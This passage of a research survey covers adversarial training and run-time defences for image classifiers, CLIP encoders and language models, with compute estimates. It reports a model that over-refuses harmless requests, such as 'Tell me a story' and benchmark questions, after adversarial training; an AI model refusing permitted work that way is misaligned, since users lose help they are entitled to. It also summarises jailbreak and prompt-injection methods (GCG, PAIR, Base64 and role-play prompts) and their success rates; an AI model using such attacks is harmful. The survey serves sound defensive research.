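Images suit adversarial training because pixel values are continuous, so PGD works on them directly. The obstacle is compute, since every attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much compute. Most research therefore used small networks and CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

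AdvXL, which Wang, Li and colleagues presented in 2024 in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, raised the size of the largest adversarially trained image model from about 200 million parameters to one billion. It also raised the training data to more than a billion images. Its models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process each patch as a token. AdvXL saves compute by making most of the training easy:

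1. In a long first stage, shrink the pictures to 112 by 112 pixels and attack them with a single PGD step. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the patches.
2. In a short second stage, use pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and three PGD steps.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested these choices on a smaller model, using ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

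| Recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| Full-size pictures throughout (four times the compute) | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| Three attack steps in the first stage (twice the compute) | 71.8 | 52.5 |
| One attack step in the second stage | 75.0 | 50.6 |
| No second stage | 68.5 | 39.3 |

A weak attack is enough for the long training stage if a short stage with full-size images follows. Even using a one-step attack throughout training gave 50.6%, whereas the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with one-step attacks had no resistance to PGD when the allowed change was large. The limit here was only 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, which may explain the difference.

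Pictures from the web come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL borrows a method from CLIP, a model by OpenAI. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and its training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify a picture $x$, CLIP compares its vector $z(x)$ with the vector $t_j$ of a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog":

$$p(j \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z(x),t_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(z(x),t_k)/\tau\big)}$$

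The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. AdvXL alters each picture so that it matches the wrong captions, then trains the image encoder to match the altered picture to the right caption. The text encoder doesn't change.

### What scale bought

The largest AdvXL model beat the best earlier results on ImageNet under three kinds of perturbation. The limits in this table apply to colour values between 0 and 1.

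| Limit on the attacker | Earlier best (%) | AdvXL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.9 | 83.9 |
| Each value changes by at most 4/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 59.6 | 71.0 |
| The changes, as one vector, have length at most 2 ($\ell_2$) | 56.2 | 70.4 |
| The sizes of the changes add up to at most 75 ($\ell_1$) | 33.8 | 46.7 |

These figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 5,000 photographs. AdvXL trained only against the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Under the $\ell_1$ limit, an attacker can switch 75 colour values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest of the picture unchanged, which the training attack could not do. Some of the robustness therefore carried over to changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, but the model still failed on more than half of the pictures under the $\ell_1$ limit.

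AdvXL used about 12 times as much compute as the model with the earlier $\ell_\infty$ record. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that it would have needed about 250 times as much without the shortcuts.

The largest model was clearly more accurate than the middle-sized one only when trained on more data. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained three model sizes on ImageNet alone, accuracy under PGD was 52.5% for the smallest, 54.7% for the middle one and 54.9% for the largest, which took more than three times as much compute as the middle one. With a version of ImageNet that has ten times as many pictures, the middle model reached 58.3% and the largest 60.5%.

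### How far more compute can go

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They adversarially trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, varying the size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the data. They then fitted a curve to the best accuracy under AutoAttack at each level of compute $F$:

$$\text{accuracy} = C\,F^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.01$$

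With this exponent, doubling the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.007, which raises 60% to 60.4%. Reaching 70% would take about five million times as much compute. This estimate is very rough, because the exponent is rounded to 0.01 and the true multiple could be anywhere from tens of thousands to tens of trillions. Debenedetti and colleagues note that accuracy grows much faster with compute in ordinary training.

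AdvXL's results look better by the same formula. Between its smallest and second-largest models, compute rose about 77-fold and accuracy under PGD rose from 52.5% to 68.2%, giving an exponent of about 0.06. This is probably because AdvXL added new images along with the compute. Debenedetti and colleagues added at most a million synthetic images, and they also found that extra data increased the benefit of compute. They couldn't reproduce a published result of 63.58%, getting 59.92% with what should have been the same set-up. Their study is good evidence against using more compute on nearly the same data, but weaker evidence about scale in general.

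Bartoldson and colleagues put data into the formula. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures from generators of different quality. Then they fitted the loss under attack as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+q)^{u}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+q)^{v}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training pictures. The quantity $q$ measures how far the synthetic pictures differ from real ones, and is 0 for a perfect generator. The other letters are constants that the fit determines. A bigger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but only better pictures can lower the third.

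According to the formula, earlier methods had used more compute than they needed. With better proportions, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three percentage points above the previous record. They trained that model on 300 million synthetic images, using more than $10^{21}$ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation).

The formula also predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ FLOP, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

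Bartoldson and colleagues then tested people on the attacked pictures, and they too scored about 90%. The attack had changed about a tenth of the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. A model that scored 90% would therefore match people, and the remaining 10% is a flaw in the test. The human study was small, though, and the compute estimate extends the curve to a billion times the compute of the largest run. The estimate also assumes current training methods, so a better algorithm could make it obsolete.

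*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best results on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, as 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. Both models use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), an add-on for already trained networks. AdvXL's published 71.0% is well above the leaderboard's best on ImageNet, where 29 of the 30 entries used no extra training data.

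Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean pictures. Bunzel compared each of the 30 robust models with an ordinary model of the same architecture on ImageNet, and the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average.

### Robust encoders for vision-language models

Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder to turn pictures into input for a language model. LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, is one of them. An attack that fools the encoder can therefore mislead the whole system. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes fine-tuning the pretrained encoder on attacked images as the efficient way to protect it, because adversarial training from scratch takes so much compute.

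Two well-known methods train CLIP's image encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures. TeCoA, by Mao and colleagues, trains the encoder to match an attacked picture to the sentence for its class. FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues, uses no labels and trains the encoder to keep its output close to the original CLIP's output for the clean picture, even when the picture has been attacked. The new encoder can therefore replace the old one in an existing system.

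In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) took the compute-intensive approach of training an encoder, ΔCLIP, on adversarially perturbed web images from the start. Each cell in this table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 4/255. None of the encoders was trained on the last three datasets.

| Encoder | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet, objects in unusual poses (%) | Stanford Cars (%) | EuroSAT, satellite images (%) |
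|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6 / 0 | 71.7 / 0 | 79.4 / 0 | 61.4 / 0 |
| TeCoA | 74.9 / 42.5 | 39.6 / 13.1 | 37.8 / 8.5 | 22.5 / 6.5 |
| FARE | 70.8 / 35.4 | 43.9 / 9.7 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 18.2 / 11.1 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 / 60.0 | 63.3 / 42.9 | 91.7 / 88.0 | 37.8 / 5.0 |

TeCoA and FARE are reasonably accurate on ImageNet but lose much of their accuracy on other datasets, even without an attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on ImageNet makes the encoder overfit to it. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis and proposes a fine-tuning method closer to CLIP's original training. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit with naturally varied images, found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. ΔCLIP mostly avoids this loss of accuracy, except on satellite images.

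ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the other two and takes larger images, so the table can't show how much of its lead comes from adversarial pretraining. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) removed these differences in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* by building versions of LLaVA around encoders of the same size and image resolution, including one from AdvXL that had trained only on captioned web images. In some versions, they also trained the rest of LLaVA on attacked images.

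Each cell in their table gives the clean result, then the result under an attack that allows changes of up to 8/255. The captioning score measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

| Encoder | Rest of LLaVA | Captioning score | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | ordinary training | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.5 / 0 |
| Ordinary CLIP | adversarial training | 54.8 / 0 | 36.5 / 0 |
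| FARE | ordinary training | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5 / 14.2 |
| AdvXL | ordinary training | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9 / 25.9 |
| AdvXL | adversarial training | 92.1 / 43.5 | 49.4 / 30.2 |

At equal size, the encoder with adversarial pretraining was far more robust than FARE and better on clean images. A much larger AdvXL encoder with further adversarial training on ImageNet reached only 34.4 on captioning under attack, so scale alone doesn't explain the difference. Training on captioned web images seems to preserve abilities that training on class labels removes.

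The second row is surprising because adversarial training around an ordinary encoder made LLaVA worse on clean images and gave it no robustness. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried the same thing and got what they call a "completely crashed model". This is probably because the attack corrupts the encoder's output before it reaches the language model, which then has little to learn from. The same training improved both teams' models when they used a robust encoder. Malik and colleagues got the best results when they left that encoder unchanged, since training it further lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

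An encoder can also seem robust because the model ignores the picture. Wang, Xie and colleagues used pixel changes of up to 16/255 to try to make LLaVA output an exact, chosen sentence. The attack succeeded 26.7% of the time with TeCoA and 65% with FARE. But TeCoA's captions fitted the pictures worse even under a weaker attack, and an irrelevant description counts as a successful defence in this test. The attack succeeded only 3.3% of the time against the version with ΔCLIP and the strongest adversarial training of the rest of LLaVA, and that version's captions stayed accurate under the weaker attack.

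### Learning only the prompt

In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Li, Guan and colleagues give a practical reason for leaving the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning every weight takes a prohibitive amount of compute as models grow to tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and adversarial training multiplies that amount. Fine-tuning can also damage what the model learned in pretraining.

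Their method, adversarial prompt tuning, keeps both of CLIP's encoders fixed. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with $M$ vectors that training can set to any values:

$$t_j = [v_1]\,[v_2]\cdots[v_M]\,[\text{class}_j]$$

The objective is the min-max formula for adversarial training, with the vectors $v$ in place of the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(x+\delta,\;t(v),\;y\big)\Big]$$

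At each training step, the trainer uses the current prompt to attack a batch of images with three steps of PGD. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$ and updates only $v$. Each vector has 512 learned parameters, so a prompt shared by all classes has 512 parameters if it uses one vector and 8,192 if it uses 16. Giving each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own 16 vectors takes about 8.2 million parameters.

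This table shows accuracy averaged over 11 datasets, first on clean images and then under attack, with attacks limited to 4/255. The method in the last row trains a new final layer, rather than a prompt, on attacked images.

| What the trainer learns | 1 picture per class (%) | 16 pictures per class (%) | All training pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (written prompts) | 33.0 / 10.3 | 33.0 / 10.3 | 33.0 / 10.3 |
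| 16 shared vectors | 33.1 / 11.4 | 51.1 / 20.2 | 54.9 / 24.8 |
| 16 vectors per class | 28.1 / 8.1 | 54.2 / 20.7 | 59.4 / 27.0 |
| A new final layer | 19.2 / 8.5 | 51.5 / 22.9 | 54.9 / 27.5 |

(For ImageNet, "all" means 100 pictures per class.)

Some of this gain comes from fitting the prompt to the task, which doesn't require attacked pictures. Li and colleagues also trained 16 shared vectors on clean pictures, with 16 pictures per class. Averaged over the datasets, the adversarially trained vectors were about 7 points more accurate than these under attack and about 4 points less accurate on clean pictures. So training on attacked pictures accounts for roughly 7 of the 10 points of robustness gained over the written prompts, and the large gain in clean accuracy comes from fitting the task.

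Rewording a written prompt helped much less. Accuracy under attack ranged only from 8.5% to 10.6% across six written prompts, including two made of random characters. But learned prompts lose most of their advantage on new tasks. A prompt that Li and colleagues trained on ImageNet raised accuracy under attack on ten other datasets from 10.4% to 12.1%.

The main limitation is that these experiments used an image encoder from TeCoA, whose weights were already adversarially trained. Li and colleagues report that their method cannot do much for an ordinary CLIP encoder. This fits the failure of adversarial training in LLaVA. A text prompt changes only the vectors that CLIP compares with the image's vector, and no choice of prompt will help much if an attacker can move the image's vector almost anywhere.

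Zhou, Xia and colleagues, in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024), went further into the network. They added two learned tokens to each of the first nine layers of both encoders, about 420,000 parameters in total, and computed the text tokens from the image tokens. If $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked version of picture $x$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(p(x),y\big) + \lambda\,\big[1+\cos(z(\tilde{x}),z(x))\big]\;\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big)$$

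The first term trains the model to classify clean pictures correctly. The KL term is small when the model gives the same class probabilities with and without the attack. The factor in square brackets pushes the two image vectors apart, because Zhou and colleagues found that training otherwise tended to produce attacks too weak for the model to learn much from. The weight $\lambda$ sets the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Raising it from 1 to 2.5 increased accuracy under attack from 36.3% to 41.4% on the classes used in training, and lowered clean accuracy from 72.0% to 68.4%.

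They compared their method with an earlier one that learns only an image prompt. Both methods used ImageNet for training, and the accuracies are averages over other datasets.

| Method | Share of ImageNet used | Learned parameters | Days on one graphics processor | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image prompt only | 100% | 240,000 | 49.9 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
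| Image prompt only | 1.25% | 70,000 | 0.65 | 42.0 | 13.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1.25% | 420,000 | 0.71 | 48.2 | 25.1 |

Zhou and colleagues' method matched the older one's robustness in about a seventieth of the time. It was faster because it used fewer images. The older method was just as fast on the same small sample but learned less from it.

They started from the ordinary pretrained CLIP, which seems to conflict with the limitation that Li and colleagues report. The results may differ because the tokens inside the image encoder can change the image's own vector, and because the attacker could change each pixel by only 1/255, a quarter of the limit in the table for Li and colleagues' method.

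Both methods are adversarial training with fewer parameters to adjust. They still have to run the inner attack on every batch, and they need gradients from inside the model. The learned prompt consists of vectors rather than words, so a service that accepts only text and images can't use it. For a flower dataset, Li and colleagues learned a single vector whose nearest word is "wannabe", but typing that word would not reproduce the vector.

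A written warning needs none of this, but Malik and colleagues found that it added little under a strong image attack unless the encoder was already robust. This fits the argument in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) that extra computation at run time helps when training has prepared the model for it.

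## What adversarial training costs, and who can run it

Adversarial training takes less than an hour on a graphics processor (GPU) with some methods and hundreds of hours with others, though people who test only prompts often say that it takes too much compute. Most of the difference in compute between methods comes from the inner attack, and a reader can estimate it from each method's settings.

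### Counting the passes

Almost all of the compute in training goes into two operations. A forward pass runs the model on an input, and a backward pass computes the gradients. Howe and colleagues add the passes for the attack search to those for the training itself. For a whole run, that gives

$$\text{total passes} = T\,(n\,a + u)$$

where $T$ is the number of weight updates, $n$ is the number of attacked examples per update, $a$ is the number of passes per attack, and $u$ is the number of passes for the weight update.

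Xhonneux and colleagues compared the number of model passes per attack in R2D2 and in their own methods, CAT and CAPO. R2D2 runs five steps of GCG on each attacked prompt. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass to get the gradient, then 512 forward passes to test 512 token swaps, for a total of 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes per attack. CAT and CAPO take ten steps on the embeddings, with one forward and one backward pass each, so their attack takes 20 passes, while R2D2's takes 128.5 times as many.

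| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked examples per update ($n$) | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Passes per attack ($a$) | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes for the weight update ($u$) | 576 | 140 | 256 |
| Updates ($T$) | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Attack's share of the total | 99% | 53% | 83% |

The paper's headline figure, that continuous attacks take 299 times less compute, is R2D2's total divided by CAPO's. Dividing by CAT's total instead gives 708. CAPO takes more passes than CAT because it attacks every example in a batch, while CAT attacks about one in eight.

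### From passes to hours

Xhonneux and colleagues also timed single updates of a Mistral model on an A100. An R2D2 update took 1,567.8 seconds, and a CAT update took 3.2 seconds. At those speeds, 2,000 R2D2 updates would take 871 hours, and 780 CAT updates would take about 42 minutes.

R2D2's developers used 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight A100s), far fewer than 871, probably mainly because they report 500 updates rather than 2,000. At the measured speed, 500 updates would take 218 GPU-hours, and differences in batch size or software could explain the remaining gap.

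With 500 updates, R2D2's total falls to about 41 million passes, which is 177 times CAT's total and 75 times CAPO's. Both methods still need far fewer passes than R2D2, but the published factor of 299 for CAPO is probably about four times too high.

The timings are also rough. A CAPO update takes five times as many passes as a CAT update, yet the paper gives 3.2 seconds for both. CAPO's shorter texts could only partly explain why the times match.

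*Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) presents a detector for attack prompts that trains in a quarter of a GPU-hour, and says that adversarial training usually takes more than 100 GPU-hours. It gives two examples, R2D2 at up to 128 GPU-hours and latent adversarial training (LAT) at 12, but only R2D2 fits the claim. CAT, which is not among the examples, also takes well under 100 GPU-hours.

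### Where the compute goes

By a standard approximation, a forward pass takes $2ND$ FLOP, where $N$ is the number of model parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. A backward pass takes $4ND$ if it computes gradients for all the weights. An attack needs gradients only for the input or hidden states, so its backward pass takes only $2ND$.

He, Lin and colleagues used this approximation to compare training methods on classifiers of film reviews. For LAT on Llama 3.1 8B, with an attack of eight steps, one training example takes:

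| Operation | FLOP, as a multiple of $ND$ |
|---|---|
| Eight forward passes for the attack | 16 |
| Eight backward passes for the attack | 13.5 |
| Three other forward passes | 6 |
| Backward passes for the weight update | 8 |
| Total | 43.5 |

The attack's backward passes take 13.5 instead of 16 because they can stop at the layer under attack, near the bottom of the network. With 7.5 billion parameters and 512 tokens, the total is 167 trillion FLOP. The attack uses about two thirds of that, so reducing its compute would save more than reducing the weight update's.

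He, Lin and colleagues compared LAT with their own method, LAT-ReFT, and two other methods. Each cell in this table gives the compute per training example in trillions of FLOP, followed by GCG's success rate after training.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 97% | – / 99% | – / 97% |
| R2D2-style, with GCG | 3,750 / 58% | 331 / 35% | 162 / 19% |
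| CAT | 185 / 8% | 76 / 35% | 32 / 19% |
| LAT | 167 / 2% | 66 / 10% | 29 / 14% |
| LAT-ReFT | 140 / 15% | 39 / 26% | 20 / 33% |

On Llama, training with GCG took 22 times as much compute as LAT and gave much worse protection. But the GCG training ran for only five rounds, and He, Lin and colleagues say more rounds might have helped. The result also depends on the task. When Pythia had to classify whether two passwords match, GCG attacks succeeded 4% of the time after R2D2-style training and 88% of the time after LAT. Those texts have only 12 to 20 tokens, so a ten-token suffix changes much more of the input than it does in a film review.

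These tests were also fairly easy. Each used 100 examples and ten steps of GCG, while Howe and colleagues' longer test used 128 steps.

### A cheaper version of latent training

LAT-ReFT saves compute in two ways. First, it freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to the hidden state $h$ at one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ picks out 64 directions in the hidden state. The correction replaces the values along those directions with new ones computed from $W$ and $b$, and leaves the rest unchanged. On Llama, the correction has only about half a million numbers to train, or 0.0066% of the parameters.

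The correction has to cover all the tokens that an attacker might change. When He, Lin and colleagues corrected only the last token on Pythia, GCG attacks still succeeded 61% of the time. Correcting the last 20 tokens reduced this to 26%.

The other saving comes from running the attack on a pruned copy of the model and then applying the result to the full one. He, Lin and colleagues score each neuron by multiplying its activation by its gradient and summing the absolute values over a sample of training data. A neuron scores highly if it is active and affects the loss. They remove the lowest-scoring quarter of the neurons in the MLP blocks, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters.

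On Pythia, this cut the compute per step by about a fifth and raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing half of the neurons raised it to 89%, because attacks on the smaller copy no longer worked well on the full model, so training on them did little to protect it. Removing a randomly chosen quarter raised it to 95%.

The published figure of 140 trillion FLOP for Llama seems to leave out the pruning. The paper's formula gives 140 trillion for the full model and about 120 trillion with a quarter of the neurons removed. The published figures for Qwen and Pythia match the formula with pruning.

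FLOP estimates don't always predict the time saved. On Qwen, LAT-ReFT takes 41% less compute than LAT by the formula, but each step was only 13% faster. Peak memory fell further, from 56 to 15 gigabytes. Many gaming GPUs have 16 gigabytes or more, so the memory savings could matter more to a small research group than the speedup.

### What eight GPUs can do

Adversarial training also makes reward models more robust. Developers use these models to score replies, then train chat models on the scores. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a chat model took 224 A100-hours with ordinary training and 672 with two rounds of adversarial training. Most of the increase came from training a second language model to find replies that the reward model scores too highly, which took 192 GPU-hours per round.

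*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes a less demanding run, which trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on four kinds of attack at once in about nine hours on four H100s, the faster successor to the A100. The most demanding robustness test took another 24 hours on one H100, two thirds as many GPU-hours as the training.

*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, estimates that researchers who fine-tune or run existing models typically need four to eight H100s. That describes what they need, which may be more than they have. With eight GPUs and a perfect division of the work, these runs would take:

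| Training run | GPU-hours | Time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| CAT, 7 billion parameters | 0.7 | 5 minutes |
| LAT | 12 | 1.5 hours |
| Reward model, 3 billion parameters, four kinds of attack | 36 | 4.5 hours |
| R2D2, 7 billion parameters | 128 | 16 hours |
| Reward model and chat model, 8 billion parameters, two adversarial rounds | 672 | 3.5 days |

The runs used different GPUs, so the table gives only a rough comparison. But a group with the hardware in the workshop's estimate could do all five.

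### Scaling to 70 billion parameters

Compute per pass grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If a CAT run takes 42 minutes of A100 time on a 7-billion-parameter model, the same run on a 70-billion-parameter model should take about 7 hours.

The FLOP count gives a second estimate. CAT makes 234,000 passes, and its texts have at most 256 tokens. CAT also leaves the original weights frozen, so a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward one. The total is at most

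$$234{,}000 \times 2 \times (70\times10^{9}) \times 256 \approx 8.4\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion FLOP per second, and training might reach 40% of that. At that rate, the CAT run would take about 19 hours on one GPU. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost less than $40. R2D2 would take about 1,280 GPU-hours and cost about $2,600.

Memory is a bigger obstacle at this size. Training all the weights with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per parameter. For 70 billion parameters, that is 1,120 gigabytes, enough to fill fourteen 80-gigabyte GPUs before counting the memory for the texts. CAT avoids most of this because it stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each, which takes 35 gigabytes, and trains only a small correction. It might therefore fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

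Testing the trained model could take longer than training it. A GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 20 minutes per request on an A100, so attacking 40 requests takes 13 hours, compared with 42 minutes for training with CAT. At 70 billion parameters, the same test would take about 133 hours. An evaluator with enough compute to run GCG on an open model therefore usually has enough to train it with CAT.

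Xhonneux and colleagues cite limited compute as the reason they did not train any models this large. The estimate of 7 to 19 hours covers a single run, and a research project involves far more than that. Theirs took at least 1,904 GPU-hours, enough for 2,700 CAT runs at the speed they measured. Ten times that would occupy eight GPUs for more than three months.

### When researchers say that training is unaffordable

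In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and nine other models on altered text without training any of them. They called training such models, or even loading them, "unaffordable". Their example was an 11-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, which they described as "already beyond the capability of most researchers and practitioners".

This was a reasonable position in early 2023, when nobody had published an adversarial training method that worked for chat models, but it is much weaker now. According to a footnote in the same paper, the tests needed at least one A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, which is more than enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model with CAT. Wang, Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that fine-tuning could change their results.

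Robey's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), describes retraining as computationally infeasible for large language models. That was already too strong as a general claim, since R2D2 and CAT both appeared that year. It is more convincing for the largest models, because a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes just to store its weights at 4 bits each.

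*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes the narrower claim that training against attackers that learn by reinforcement learning is almost infeasible outside the leading companies. The amount of compute OpenAI used for GPT-Red supports this view. PIPETTE shows that adversarial training is possible on a smaller scale, at least with attacks that don't change as the agent improves.

Chen, Peng and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, used a less demanding attack. They trained Qwen3.6-27B to resist prompt injection, using PAIR to write the injections and keeping the best of 240 attempts for each example. If every attempt takes one query each to the attacker, the agent and the judge, each example needs 720 queries. To save time, they ran the queries for all the examples in a batch in parallel.

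On AgentDojo, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded 8.8% of the time against their model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Part of this gain comes from a new loss function, but the training attacks alone reduced attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack. The researchers found no noticeable loss of ordinary ability on nine benchmarks. So by late 2026, a mainly academic group could adversarially train a capable agent model with 27 billion parameters, and lack of compute was no longer a good general reason to skip adversarial training for small open models.

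### When the weights are out of reach

Wang, Hu and colleagues could not have trained ChatGPT even with more GPUs, because OpenAI does not release its weights. At the time, ChatGPT also had no API for sending it test questions automatically, which is one reason they used only about 2,000 examples. Cheaper training methods would not give outsiders the access they need to train a closed model.

Some companies offer a partial solution by letting customers fine-tune a closed model on examples they upload. The customer gets no gradients, so GCG and embedding attacks can't run on the model. PAIR needs only text, so a customer could use it to find attacks and upload them with the right responses. But the company controls the training settings and may reject a file of harmful requests.

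Testing through a text interface can be expensive too. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) reworded task instructions to see how much a model's performance would fall. Finding one bad wording took about 100 passes through a dataset, or about 87,000 queries for their 872 film-review sentences. They considered this too expensive for GPT-4, so they tested it with the wordings they had found for ChatGPT.

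GPT-4's performance fell by 8% on average and ChatGPT's by 18%. Zhu and colleagues point out that GPT-4's drop may be smaller because attacks on one model transfer poorly to another, not because GPT-4 is more robust.

Some prompting defences and filters also take a lot of compute. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), which compares defences placed around language models, used only a sample of its test data, partly because several defences took so much compute. An evaluator who skips adversarial training may therefore still lack the compute for a thorough test.

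### The work of data and tuning

A team with enough GPUs and access to the weights still has to build the training data and find settings that work. CAT's five important settings are the weights of its three losses and the cut-offs for two of them. In early experiments, the loss that discourages harmful answers tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering ordinary requests. LAT also needs a search over layers and attack sizes. He, Lin and colleagues used about 800 GPU-hours in their project, although a single training step took less than a second on the two models they timed.

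Poor training data can cause failures that the usual tests miss. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that common datasets of harmful requests consist mostly of commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The R2D2 version of Zephyr refused to explain how to build a bomb when the request began with "Tell me", but it also refused "Tell me a story". When the requests began with "Could you please", it answered both. The model had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, regardless of their content.

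Standard knowledge tests missed this because they usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn in a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues put the template back, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 multiple-choice questions, their own CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none. To find such problems, a developer has to write harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones and read the replies.

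Sharing data can reduce both the work and the compute. Chen, Peng and colleagues released their training set with the finished injections, so others can train on it without searching for attacks. In their tests, training on this set reduced attack success by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5. But the attacks don't change as the new model learns, and MixAT gave much weaker protection when its attacks were computed in advance.

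## Defending by prompt, by example and by longer reasoning

Run-time defences range from one sentence added to the prompt to thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer. They add some compute to every query, whereas adversarial training adds compute only during training.

### A safety reminder

The simplest defence is to put a reminder to answer responsibly around the user's text or in the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, reported that this cut the success rate of jailbreaks against ChatGPT from 67.21% to 19.34%. A reminder adds only a few dozen tokens to each query.

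Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, ran 250 jailbreak prompts on each of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested four defences on two of the models, using ten prompts that disguise a request, for instance in Base64 code, and ten that ask the model to play a role. These are the attack success rates:

| Defence | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
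|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 45 |
| Self-reminder | 10 | 5 |
| Rewording the request first | 60 | 5 |
| Blocking suspicious keywords | 35 | 25 |
| Blocking odd-looking text | 50 | 45 |

The self-reminder stopped eight of the ten attacks that had succeeded on Mistral and eight of the nine on Llama. Chance is an unlikely explanation (p is about 0.01 for each model), but the way attacks were judged may explain part of the drop. The judge was a fixed rule that searched for certain refusal phrases and missed any written with curly apostrophes. Across the seven models without defences, at least 80 of the 472 successes it counted were actually refusals, 49 of them from Llama 3.1. A reminder can change how a model words its refusals, so the model may already have been refusing some of the attacks that the reminder appeared to stop, in wording that the rule missed. Niloy and Rahaman call the result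 provisional.

Their attacks were also static. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares fixed prompts with an adaptive attacker on 300 HarmBench requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive attacker succeeded 47.7% of the time without a defence and 16.3% of the time with a self-reminder. On Qwen2.5 7B, the paper's own defence let through 45.0% of attacks, 15.3 points fewer than the self-reminder, which therefore let through about 60%. A self-reminder that works well on one model can thus fail to stop most attacks on another.

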